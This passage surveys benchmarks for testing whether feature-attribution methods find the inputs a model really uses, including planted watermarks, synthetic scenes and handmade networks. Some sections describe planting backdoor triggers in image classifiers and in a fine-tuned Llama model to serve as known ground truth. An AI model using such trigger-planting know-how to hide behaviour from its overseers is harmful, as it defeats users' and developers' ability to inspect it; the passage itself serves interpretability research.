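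Judging attribution methods by their agreement with people can also favor the wrong one. On the film reviews, attention weights had an average precision of 0.42 against the human marks, compared with 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores. Yet deleting LIME's top tokens lowered the model's confidence more than deleting attention's. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but LIME's top tokens had the largest effect on the model in six.

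One of attention's wins may not even show agreement, because tied scores could have produced it. On the trial reports, attention's average precision was 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores, although deleting its top tokens did not lower the model's confidence at all. If every token had the same attention weight, software that draws a straight line between the two ends of the precision-recall curve would return (1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507, which is almost exactly attention's score.

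DeYoung and colleagues present agreement with human rationales as a measure of plausibility only. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement in faithfulness tests. They also rule out human labels, partly because an explanation should work as well for wrong predictions as for right ones. Human labels showing why a review is positive don't help check an explanation of why the model called it negative.

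Boxes and outlines drawn around objects in photographs have the same defect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a true explanation depends on both the input and the model, but the position of a bird in a photograph depends only on the photograph. Suppose one model recognises a species by its beak and another by the reeds behind it. A box around the bird would be the ground truth for both, so a method that explained both models correctly would score badly on the one that uses the reeds.

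A low score against human marks may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model used something unexpected. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem. High scores are ambiguous too, because a method that highlights the most prominent object in every photograph would score well whatever the model used.

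### Why planting a feature is not enough

Researchers can try to make sure they know which inputs a model uses by adding a feature to the data themselves and training a model on the result. As DFKI's catalogue notes, researchers who compare attributions with such a ground truth usually assume that an accurate model has learned the intended features.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a small counterexample to this assumption. They trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge, and it classified both correctly. When they showed it only the edge objects, it was still right every time, but with only the central objects it was right half the time, which is chance. A researcher who had taken both objects as the ground truth would have marked down a method for correctly ignoring the central one.

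Researchers still infer from a model's high accuracy which inputs it used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) rejects outlines of real objects as ground truth because a model may use the background, so it places geometric shapes on crowded picture-book scenes. It infers from about 99% accuracy that the models use the shapes. This is reasonable if the scenes carry no information about the class. But a network could tell a square from a circle by its corners alone, so the ground truth, which covers the whole shape, may include parts the network didn't use.

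For an earlier benchmark, BAM, Yang and Kim (2019) claim only that an input matters more to one network than to another, not that they know how much it matters to either. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, they pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 100,000 images that covered every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. A pasted dog therefore matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and an attribution method should give it more importance in the object network.

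Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks. Yang and Kim also compared images within the scene network, where a pasted object should receive less attribution than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. In another test, they added a dog-like patch adjusted to barely change the network's output. In over 80% of images, most other methods gave the patch much more attribution than the scenery it replaced. The plain gradient did well in both these tests but poorly in the comparison between networks, so the ranking of methods depends on the test.

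The objection to BAM concerns a different set of its models, ten scene networks that Yang and Kim trained on data with dogs in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. When dogs appear only in bamboo forests, either the dog or the bamboo identifies the class perfectly. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could then ignore the dog and rely on the background alone, so an attribution method can't be required to highlight the dog. They found the same weakness in a benchmark of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds, where a trained model was accurate when given only the foreground or only the background.

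Yang and Kim checked by removing the dog. In the network that had seen dogs only in bamboo forests, accuracy on that class fell from 97% to 78%, so the network used the dog but could usually classify the image correctly without it. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points in all the networks with dogs in one to six classes, and by close to zero in the rest. That supports two levels of importance rather than the gradual scale that Yang and Kim describe. Zhou and colleagues add that an image without its usual dog is unlike the training images, so some of the fall may come from unfamiliarity. This objection is weaker for the comparison between the object and scene networks, because every object appears equally often in every scene and so cannot help identify the scene.

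### Making the planted feature indispensable

Zhou and colleagues remove the other way the model could reach its answer before training it. In their example, a developer has X-rays labelled "cancer" or "healthy" and wants to guarantee that the model uses a watermark.

1. The developer goes through the images, keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise.
2. The developer then adds the watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer" and leaves the others alone.
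3. Finally, the developer trains a model on the new labels and measures its accuracy on test images that went through the same two steps.

Suppose r is 0.8. A model that ignores the watermark but reads the medical signs perfectly knows the original label of every image. The new label agrees with the original in 80% of cases, and the medical signs do not reveal which cases those are. The model will therefore be right 80% of the time on average. If r is 0.2, it does best by giving the opposite answer, and is again right 80% of the time. In general, the expected accuracy of a binary classifier that ignores the planted feature satisfies

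accuracy without the planted feature ≤ max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the limit is 50%, since the new labels are unrelated to the original content. A model that uses the watermark can reach 100% at any r. With more than two classes, the developer needs a table of the probability that each old label becomes each new one, and the limit is the largest entry.

A model whose accuracy is above the limit either relies on the watermark or got lucky on a finite test set. By the binomial distribution, with 200 test images and r = 0.5, a model that ignores the watermark has about a 0.3% chance of getting 60% or more right, and almost no chance of reaching 95%. Accuracy must be measured on test images because a large network can memorise flipped labels in its training data.

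This answers much of the criticism in AttributionLab, where Zhang and colleagues list this design among those that cannot guarantee what a model learns. The limit does guarantee that the model uses the planted feature, though not that it uses every part of it. It also largely settles whether the model or the explanation is at fault. If a model is 95% accurate at r = 0.5 and the explanation ignores the watermark, the explanation is wrong.

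### Why the ground truth includes places without a mark

Zhou and colleagues use the term "effective region" for the pixels that a manipulation changes. A model can use the absence of a mark as well as its presence, so the ground truth for an image may include more than the effective region of the mark on that image.

If positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom edge, a model could use only the top edge, predicting "positive" if there is a watermark there and "negative" if there is not. For a negative image, the correct saliency map would highlight the empty top edge. If the ground truth contained only the bottom edge, where this image has its watermark, the correct map would fail the test completely.

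The ground truth therefore has to be the union of all regions that any of the manipulations could change. Zhou and colleagues call this the joint effective region. In the two-edge example, it contains both edges for every image. In the X-ray example, it is the area where the watermark can appear, even on X-rays without one.

The union makes the test more lenient, because a map that highlights only the bottom edge gets a full score even if the model uses only the top edge. The region counted as correct also grows when the position of a mark varies. Zhou and colleagues place their watermark at random inside a rectangle and count the whole rectangle, although the text fills only part of it.

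### How five saliency methods did

For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of eight bird species that form four easily confused pairs, with 1,000 training images and 100 test images per species. They trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network of moderate size, from scratch. The planted features, which resemble accidents of data collection, were a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark made up of "IMG" and four random digits.

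Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models, each on a random pair of similar species with a random manipulation. They assigned labels at random (r = 0.5) and applied the manipulation only to the positive class. Test accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs, and they evaluated explanations of those models. Their score, the share of absolute attribution inside the joint effective region, is mass accuracy with the signs removed. Since nothing outside that region predicts the label, they expected a share close to 1 regardless of the region's size.

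None of the five methods reached that consistently. They were gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image. Random attribution would place 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect result. An average pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, but 31% of the attribution still went to pixels that carried no information about the label.

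Results vary widely between manipulations, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect cannot tell from the averages how far to trust the map. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and answers "negative" by default when there is none. Methods such as LIME can also hide an existing watermark more easily than they can add a missing one. Someone who examined only the negative predictions could therefore miss the watermark's role.

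Two further experiments varied how much the models relied on the feature and how visible it was. As a model's test accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the planted feature, so the feature's share of attribution should rise too. This share rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks. To vary visibility, Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 models with five strengths of each manipulation, such as watermark text from 7 to 15 pixels high. If a model uses both faint and bold marks, a method should find them equally well. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, which is a problem because people need the most help with faint marks. The other methods showed no consistent trend.

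### When the model can use both

Real shortcuts usually exist alongside genuine signs. Zhou and colleagues imitated this by raising r from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with 120 models in all, so that the birds became informative again. They then needed an expected share for the planted feature, and derived one from Shapley values, with accuracy as the payoff and two players, the manipulated region M and the rest of the image O. If a(S) is the accuracy when only the features in S are available, the value of M is

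v(M) = ½ × [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M and O) − a(O)]

Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most r with O alone, and p, the model's normal accuracy, with M, whether or not O is included. M's share, which is v(M) divided by the sum of both players' values, is therefore at least (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1), or 1.5 − r for a perfect model.

| Probability of keeping the label (r) | Best expected accuracy without the planted feature | Smallest Shapley share of the planted feature, perfect model |
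|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% |

All 120 models were more than 95% accurate. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient also followed the expected range, but only on images with the watermark. Neither method showed the pattern for the other manipulations. Whether the two species looked alike made no clear difference.

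Zhou and colleagues find the mismatch concerning, but it is weaker evidence than the results at r = 0.5. Their definition of a(M) treats images that agree on M as interchangeable. These images all have the same label, so a(M) equals p even for a model that does not use M. At r = 1.0, the definition would require half of the attribution to go to the watermark even if the model used only the birds. Zhou and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. A method that fell below the range could be correct about such a model.

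### Attention and rationale models

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. Since the labels were random, it had to use the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words.

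In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The first model trained on reviews with an informative first half attended only to the informative articles. Zhou and colleagues then trained each of their three models ten more times, and that pattern did not hold.

| Where articles match the label | Articles | Share of words | Share of attention, mean ± standard deviation over 11 runs |
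|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | informative | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4% |
| First half | informative | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7% |
| First half | uninformative | 3.8% | 5.9% ± 4.0% |
| Second half | informative | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4% |
| Second half | uninformative | 4.1% | 12.6% ± 9.3% |

When the informative articles were in the second half, the uninformative ones received just as much attention. The standard deviation was 25.7 points, so a single training run could have supported almost any conclusion about attention.

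Despite these figures, the models must have used the articles to reach their accuracy. An LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer receives it, so attention on "beer" can include information from the article in front of it. DeYoung and colleagues give this mixing as the likely reason attention weights are often unfaithful. The result applies only to attention over such mixed representations, not to other ways of scoring words.

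Rationale models, which select words and classify only from the selection, did much better. Zhou and colleagues trained two variants to select between 7% and 15% of the words. When articles throughout the review were informative, all but one of the models had nearly the best precision and recall possible at their selection rate. The exception tended to select the first few words of a review, which still included some articles.

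The models had more difficulty with the version with two halves. They selected almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed informative ones, especially in the variant trained by reinforcement learning. The classifier receives only the selected words, so the decisive ones must be among them. But a reader still cannot tell which selected words the classifier ignored, or distinguish an irrelevant "the" from a decisive one.

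### What remains uncertain in this design

An accuracy above the limit shows that the decisive information is inside the joint effective region, but not where in that region. If a review has ten informative articles, one is enough to determine the answer, and the model may use any of them. Recall over all ten then measures how much of the available evidence a method lists, but the model may have used only part of that evidence.

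Zhou and colleagues also claim that features outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. That holds for each outside feature on its own, but not necessarily for features in combination. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes images in which background pixels carry no information about the class but share their noise with the pixels that do. A model can use these background pixels, called suppressors, to remove the noise. The bird photographs could work similarly, because a network can better judge whether the centre is unusually dark if it compares the centre with the edges. Some attribution outside the region would then be correct, so a correct attribution could have a share below 1. This explanation is less convincing for a watermark, which a network can recognise from the watermark's own pixels.

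The ground-truth regions in the image tests were also often large. Finding a region that covers 40% of an image is much easier than finding a timestamp that covers 2.4% of an X-ray. The image tests had no watermark that was equally visible but useless for the prediction, whereas the beer reviews included uninformative articles as a control. This matters because *Feature salience* (2026) found that methods highlight watermarks largely regardless of their role in training. SHAP's better results on larger watermarks could partly reflect their visibility.

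ResNet-34 and LSTMs are small and old, so the scores may not carry over to today's models. The accuracy limit does, because it depends only on the labels. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use this limit for a dry run before examining the real model. In the dry run, they train a model that must use a known feature and check that their attribution method finds it. Failure is a good reason to distrust the method, but success is weaker evidence, because at r = 0.5 the model had nothing to learn except the planted feature. Raising r makes the task more realistic, but then nobody knows exactly how much the model relies on the planted feature and how much on the rest.

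Researchers can also measure each input's influence by testing the trained model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one part of an artificial image at a time and take the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. This makes no assumption about what the model learned, and artificial images allow clean removals that photographs do not. But it has the same weakness as deletion tests in the OR case, where either of two parts is enough for the answer. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so both parts get an importance of zero.

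## How do methods score on artificial models and scenes built for the test?

Besides controlling the labels, some researchers generate the images, so they know what every pixel shows, and some write the network's weights themselves, so they know which inputs it uses. More control makes the ground truth more certain but the model less like those in everyday use.

### Scenes with one relevant object

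CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions about them. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 new scenes for their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, each with 3 to 10 objects, and recorded which pixels belong to which object. If the question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the ground truth is that sphere's pixels. Another question about the same scene can have a different ground truth, so a method can't do well by always highlighting the most striking object.

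The network being explained is a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image regions based on the question. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 single-object questions correctly, and the scores cover those correct answers. The table shows mean mass accuracy and rank accuracy for seven methods. Guided backpropagation computes a variant of the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Large objects have more than 1,000 pixels.

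| Method | Mass, all sizes | Rank, all sizes | Mass, large objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
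| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Object size strongly affects the scores of the weaker methods. The plain gradient's mass accuracy is 0.82 on large objects, slightly above that of integrated gradients, but over all sizes it is 22 points lower. Some of the gain on large objects comes from the higher base rate. Still, a benchmark with only large objects would have hidden most of the differences between methods, which appear when the target is small.

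Integrated gradients place 97% of their attribution on objects but only 71% on the right one, so when they miss the target, they mostly highlight another object. For someone looking for the decisive object, this may be worse than attribution scattered over the background, because a second highlighted object looks like a reasonable answer.

As with the pooling rules, Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself, so these are best-case scores. Integrated gradients score only 0.27 on both measures with the usual black reference image. The higher scores in the table come from a grey reference, set to the average colour of the training images. SmoothGrad would lose at least 0.10 of mass accuracy with the settings its inventors recommend. Layer-wise relevance propagation has several rules for splitting a neuron's share, one of which did very poorly when applied to every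 layer.

The ground truth is valid only if the network relies on the object itself. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, note that relevance can leak into the object's shadow, which lies outside the marked pixels. Arras and colleagues concede that the network could use shadows to judge shapes. They also tested the methods on questions about colour, which is visible only on the object. Mass accuracy rose only from 0.85 to 0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation and fell from 0.71 to 0.70 for integrated gradients. Shadows therefore probably explain little of the shortfall. The check doesn't rule them out, because the network has to find a sphere before it can identify the sphere's colour, and the shadow could help with that.

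Questions that relate several objects have no single correct ground truth. Arras and colleagues define three ground truths, ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object involved in any step of the reasoning. Under the narrowest definition, layer-wise relevance propagation has a mass accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients. Under the widest, the scores are closer, at 0.91 and 0.87.

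### A few predictive inputs among many noisy ones

*ChaosMining* (2024) tests the sparse case more directly. In its tabular data, a formula computes the target from a few features, and the standard setup adds 100 noise features. The score is precision at k, with k set to the number of features in the formula. If the formula uses two, a random ranking scores about 2%. The image version pastes a small photograph onto a larger background, and the network must classify the photograph. In the audio version, one of ten channels carries a spoken command.

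The four methods tested were the plain gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference input back through the network) and feature ablation (which removes features and records the change in output). On the tabular data, the gradient had the highest precision throughout, and all four methods did better when the network predicted better. Networks predicted better with more data, fewer noisy features and more layers. They predicted worse with wider layers, possibly because the extra neurons memorised noise.

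The link between how well a network predicts and how well attribution methods score on it is hard to interpret. Only the features in the formula carry information about the target, so a network must use them to predict well. If it predicts badly, it may have learned to rely on noise, and a method that correctly highlights that noise would lose precision.

Using the same ground truth for every example of a formula may also favor the gradient. Suppose the formula is 3a + b, and a is 0.01 in one example. The gradient for a is still 3, so a ranks high. Integrated gradients from a reference of zero give it 0.03, which is correct, since a added almost nothing to this output. A noise feature with a value of 1 and a learned weight of 0.05 would rank above a, and integrated gradients would lose precision.

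In the image tests, networks and attribution methods both did better with a photograph of flowers as the background than with random noise. They also did better when the pasted photograph was always in the centre, especially with vision transformers, which cut the image into patches. The gradient was again usually the best method, but feature ablation did better than it with flower backgrounds and a fixed position. In the audio tests, integrated gradients did worst with every network, and *ChaosMining* suggests the all-zero reference as one reason.

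A single stray pixel can sharply lower the image score. *ChaosMining* draws the smallest rectangle around the top-scored pixels and computes its overlap (IoU) with the pasted photograph. Suppose the photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, in the centre of a 224 by 224 image. If 1,023 of the 1,024 selected pixels are correct and one lies in the top left corner, the rectangle grows to 128 by 128 pixels. Precision is 99.9%, but the overlap is only about 0.06. Methods that produce compact maps have an advantage under this rule.

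Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, avoids the problem with the formula 3a + b by computing a separate ground truth for each example. A feature's ground-truth score is the slope of the true formula with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. The data have three classes and 20 features, of which 5 or 6 are informative. The paper tests a new method, AGOP-IxG, which adjusts gradient times input by damping directions in which the network's output rarely changed on the training data.

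When the classes depend on weighted sums of features, LIME has the highest top-k precision (0.92), followed by AGOP-IxG (0.90), SHAP (0.80) and integrated gradients (0.69). This is the ideal case for LIME because it fits a weighted sum. When the classes depend on products of features, LIME drops to 0.37, while AGOP-IxG reaches 0.52 and SHAP 0.48. On a third task, with sines and squares, SHAP and AGOP-IxG tie at 0.51, but AGOP-IxG places 24% of its attribution on uninformative features, compared with 41% for SHAP and 75% if attribution were spread evenly.

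The low precision on the last two tasks may come partly from how it is measured. In the task with sines and squares, k is 5, but each class has its own formula with only two or three features. If the ground truth comes from the predicted class's formula alone, two or three of the top five places in the true ranking are filled arbitrarily by features with a true score of zero, so even a perfect method could not reliably reach a precision of 1.

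### A trigger that controls the answer

Yang and colleagues' BackX benchmark uses a backdoor, a pattern that makes a network give an answer an attacker chose. They propose four criteria for a fair test of attribution methods and rate existing designs against them.

| Criterion | Meaning | A design that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Functional mapping invariance | The test does not change the model it explains | Retraining the model on altered images |
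| Input distribution invariance | Test inputs resemble the training data | Replacing pixels with zeros or noise |
| Attribution verifiability | The correct attribution is known | Using outlines drawn around objects |
| Metric sensitivity | The score responds to any change in the attribution | Comparing only the highlighted region with the marked one |

Yang and colleagues give BackX 3.5 points out of 4 and no other design more than 3. They wrote the criteria and awarded the points, so the ranking of benchmarks carries little weight, but the criteria are useful for finding weaknesses. BackX works in five steps:

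1. Add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images, relabel those images as the target class, and retrain the network on the result.
2. Record the network's outputs for each test image with and without the trigger.
3. Use an attribution method to explain why the network chose the target class for the image with the trigger.
4. Replace the highest-scored pixels with the same pixels from the clean image.
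5. Measure how much of the trigger the method found and how far the output has returned to normal.

The fourth step is what distinguishes BackX from an ordinary deletion test. Blanking out pixels produces unfamiliar images, whereas restoring them from the clean image moves the input back towards a real photograph. If x is the clean image, x̃ the image with the trigger, x̂ the partly restored image and f the output for the target class, the share of the trigger's effect that remains is

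remaining effect = [f(x̂) − f(x)] / [f(x̃) − f(x)]

If the output is 2 for the clean image, 10 with the trigger and 4 after the restoration, a quarter of the effect remains. Yang and colleagues also measure how far the output for the true class recovers. Without this measure, a method could score well by finding pixels that disturb the target class in some unrelated way. They also report trigger recall, the fraction of the trigger's pixels that the method finds.

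Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on backdoored models, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10, traffic signs, and the larger photographs of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a half-transparent trigger produced the target class every time, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%. Methods that score single pixels generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method that enlarges coarse grids. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients and its variants did best on traffic signs and had steadier results across datasets. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the trigger. All nine methods were better at lowering the output for the target class than at restoring the output for the true class.

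In BackX, Yang and colleagues found that more visible triggers were not easier to find. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, but they varied the size of the text, while Yang and colleagues varied the trigger's transparency. BackX cannot show whether transparency affects SHAP, because Yang and colleagues left out both SHAP and LIME, citing the computation they require and doubts about their reliability. They also left out layer-wise relevance propagation, the best-scoring method on CLEVR-XAI, because it violates axioms they consider basic, so BackX cannot show whether those violations matter in practice.

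A successful backdoor shows that the trigger decides the answer, but the network may need only part of the trigger. Restoring pixels then has the same weakness as deleting them in the OR case. Restoration can also be too easy. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of the test with the faintest triggers, which differ from image to image, because these triggers had such a weak effect on large photographs that even random attributions could undo it.

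### A network with weights set by hand

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. Their images contain patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and the network identifies the colour that covers the most pixels. To detect the colour (255, 127, 0), for example, the network computes three numbers for each pixel, each of which is 1 if the red, green or blue value matches and 0 otherwise. It adds them, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour.

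Removing a pixel of a target colour lowers that colour's count by exactly one, so all such pixels are equally relevant. Pixels of the winning colour contribute positively to the answer, and pixels of the other colours contribute negatively. The ground truth therefore includes the sign of each contribution, which the trained networks in the earlier tests could not provide.

Zhang and colleagues use versions of precision and recall that need no budget. If aᵢ is the attribution score of pixel i, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gᵢ is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, then

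precision = Σ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σ |aᵢ|  recall = Σ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σ |gᵢ|

This precision is mass accuracy without the signs. The recall is unusual because it is high only if all relevant pixels score close to the maximum. Suppose 100 pixels are relevant, and a method gives one of them a score of 1, the other 99 a score of 0.1, and all irrelevant pixels a score of 0. Its ranking and precision are perfect, but its recall is 0.11 and its F1 is 0.20. The penalty is fair here because the relevant pixels should get equal scores for this network, but it is little evidence of whether a method would find the right pixels.

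A method fails the test if its F1 is below 0.5. Attribution methods are claimed to work on any network of a given kind, so a single failure refutes that claim, while a pass is only weak evidence for it.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks | if signs are ignored | for positive or negative evidence separately |
| LIME | with image segments from SAM or Quickshift | with segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
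| Integrated gradients | if the reference is the background colour | if the reference is black |
| Occlusion, which covers parts of the image | if the cover has the background colour | if the cover is black |
| Grad-CAM | for positive evidence, against a blurred ground truth | not designed to show negative evidence |

Grad-CAM had high recall but lost precision when its coarse grid was enlarged to the size of the image. Extremal perturbation, which searches for a mask that preserves the output, also had high recall but lost precision because its masks included pixels that did not support the answer.

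A small change in the reference colour can decide the outcome for integrated gradients. The background colour is (20, 20, 20), which most people could hardly tell from black. If the reference has the same colour, a background pixel's difference from it is zero, so the pixel's score is also zero. If the reference is black, the difference is 20 in each channel, and background pixels can receive attribution. A photograph has no single correct background colour, so the user of a real network cannot directly fix this by matching the reference to the background.

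Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check the deletion test and its counterpart, insertion, which adds highly scored pixels to a blank image. Insertion's ranking of the methods agreed only moderately with the ground truth (rank correlation 0.42), and deletion's agreed more closely (0.61). When they made the network react erratically to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may, the correlations fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion.

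### Small networks for single behaviors

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on computations other than counting coloured pixels. Lee, Wong and colleagues built a separate network for each behavior, much as programmers write a small test for each function. They know the attribution score each feature should get, so they measure each method's mean squared error against those scores, and lower values are better. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on the same data.

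In the cancellation test, one feature switches off the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests a healthy patient, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the interaction test, a category sets the weight of a number, as when a client's age group determines how much salary counts towards a credit score. In the discontinuity test, the slope of the output jumps at certain values, and the score is based on how strongly the attributions react to a tiny change in the input.

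| Behavior | Network | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | handmade | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Cancellation | trained | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.253 |
| Interaction | handmade | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Interaction | trained | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.104 |
| Discontinuity | handmade | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Discontinuity | trained | 17.9 | 1.0 | 55.2 |

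In the handmade cancellation network, the second feature brings a neuron's output to zero, where its gradient is also zero, so integrated gradients miss both features. Shapley values do better because their calculation also includes each feature without the other. In the trained networks, the error of integrated gradients is two thirds lower. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, some of which stay active.

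The interaction test is less clear-cut. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both match the expected scores exactly, which suggests that those scores give the numeric feature all the credit and the categorical feature none. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones. For an old client with a salary of 2, the output is 6. With a young client without salary as the reference, the Shapley values are 4 for salary and 2 for age, rather than 6 and 0, because age determines the weight. Part of the Shapley values' measured error therefore comes from a different and equally defensible way of sharing credit.

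Discontinuities in attribution scores are easy to see in a model that outputs x − 100 if x is above 100, and 0 otherwise. At x = 100.1 the output is only 0.1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 100.1. When x is just below 100, the score is 0. The sensitivity of gradient times input was 96.6 in the trained networks, compared with 1.9 in the handmade networks. Another test checks whether a method can give a nonzero score to an input whose value is zero, such as a heart rate of 0. Gradient times input always fails this test because it multiplies the gradient by zero.

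These tests can also find faults in software. In Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, DeepLIFT gave large scores to features that had no effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong kind of output. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero. A test on a trained network could not have located the fault as clearly, because a strange score might have reflected something the network had learned.

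### Precision and recall in theory

If a network's formula is known, precision and recall can in principle be calculated from it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, begin with a linear model. A feature is important if the absolute value of its weight exceeds a threshold β, and a method finds it if the absolute value of its attribution score is at least α. Precision and recall are then calculated as usual, but with a threshold on the scores instead of a fixed budget. Multiplying all scores by ten can therefore change the result without changing the ranking.

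In their framework, the score of a feature is a weighted average of the model's output over possible inputs, and each feature can have its own weighting. For a linear model with weights w, this average is w · m, where m is the centre of the feature's weighting. Recall is perfect if |w · m| is at least α for every important feature. This condition is easy to meet. For example, if four features have weights 1, 1, 0 and 0, and all share a centre with every value at ½, each feature gets a score of 1. At α = 0.5, recall is perfect but precision is 0.5, because the scores don't distinguish the two useful features from the two useless ones.

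Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the analysis to precision and to ReLU networks, which set negative values inside the network to zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. They derive an exact expression for the score of feature j:

score of feature j = Σ μⱼ(P) × (a_P · m_P + b_P), summed over all regions P

Here a_P and b_P are the weights and the constant of the formula in region P, μⱼ(P) is the importance the method gives the region for feature j, and m_P is the region's centre under that weighting. The expression is exact, but it doesn't determine which features are important. A feature can have a large weight in one region and zero weight in the next, so a single list of important features for the whole network is much harder to justify than one for a linear model.

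### What certainty costs

Findings about how a method computes its scores carry over between test designs better than rankings do. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the reference input in both AttributionLab's handmade network and the trained Relation Network, so this weakness is unlikely to come from the design of either test. The plain gradient ranked first in most of *ChaosMining*'s tests but was among the weaker methods on CLEVR-XAI. Handmade networks can also mislead, since they made integrated gradients look worse at handling cancellation and better at handling discontinuities than trained networks did.

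With trained networks, it is again uncertain which inputs the network uses. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds, with every combination of shape and background equally common. Integrated gradients put 95% of the attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network but only 68% for a vision transformer. The difference could mean that the transformer used more of the background or that the method works less well on transformers.

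The same trade-off appears within a single test of a language model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They also made a second version that gave the response more reliably but lost more of its ability at other tasks. The table shows the average share of attribution assigned to the trigger word, which can be negative because individual scores can be positive or negative.

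| Method | Less reliable trigger | More reliable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods rank in the same order in both versions, but feature ablation is nearly useless on the version that kept more of its abilities and perfect on the more damaged one. In the less damaged version, other words in the prompt may have influenced the response, so a low share for the trigger could be partly correct. The methods may also have failed to find the trigger in a model that behaved more normally. The right answer is fairly clear only in the more damaged version, and a perfect score there is weak evidence that the method would work on a model people would want to use.

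## Do the methods find one or two decisive words in a text classifier?

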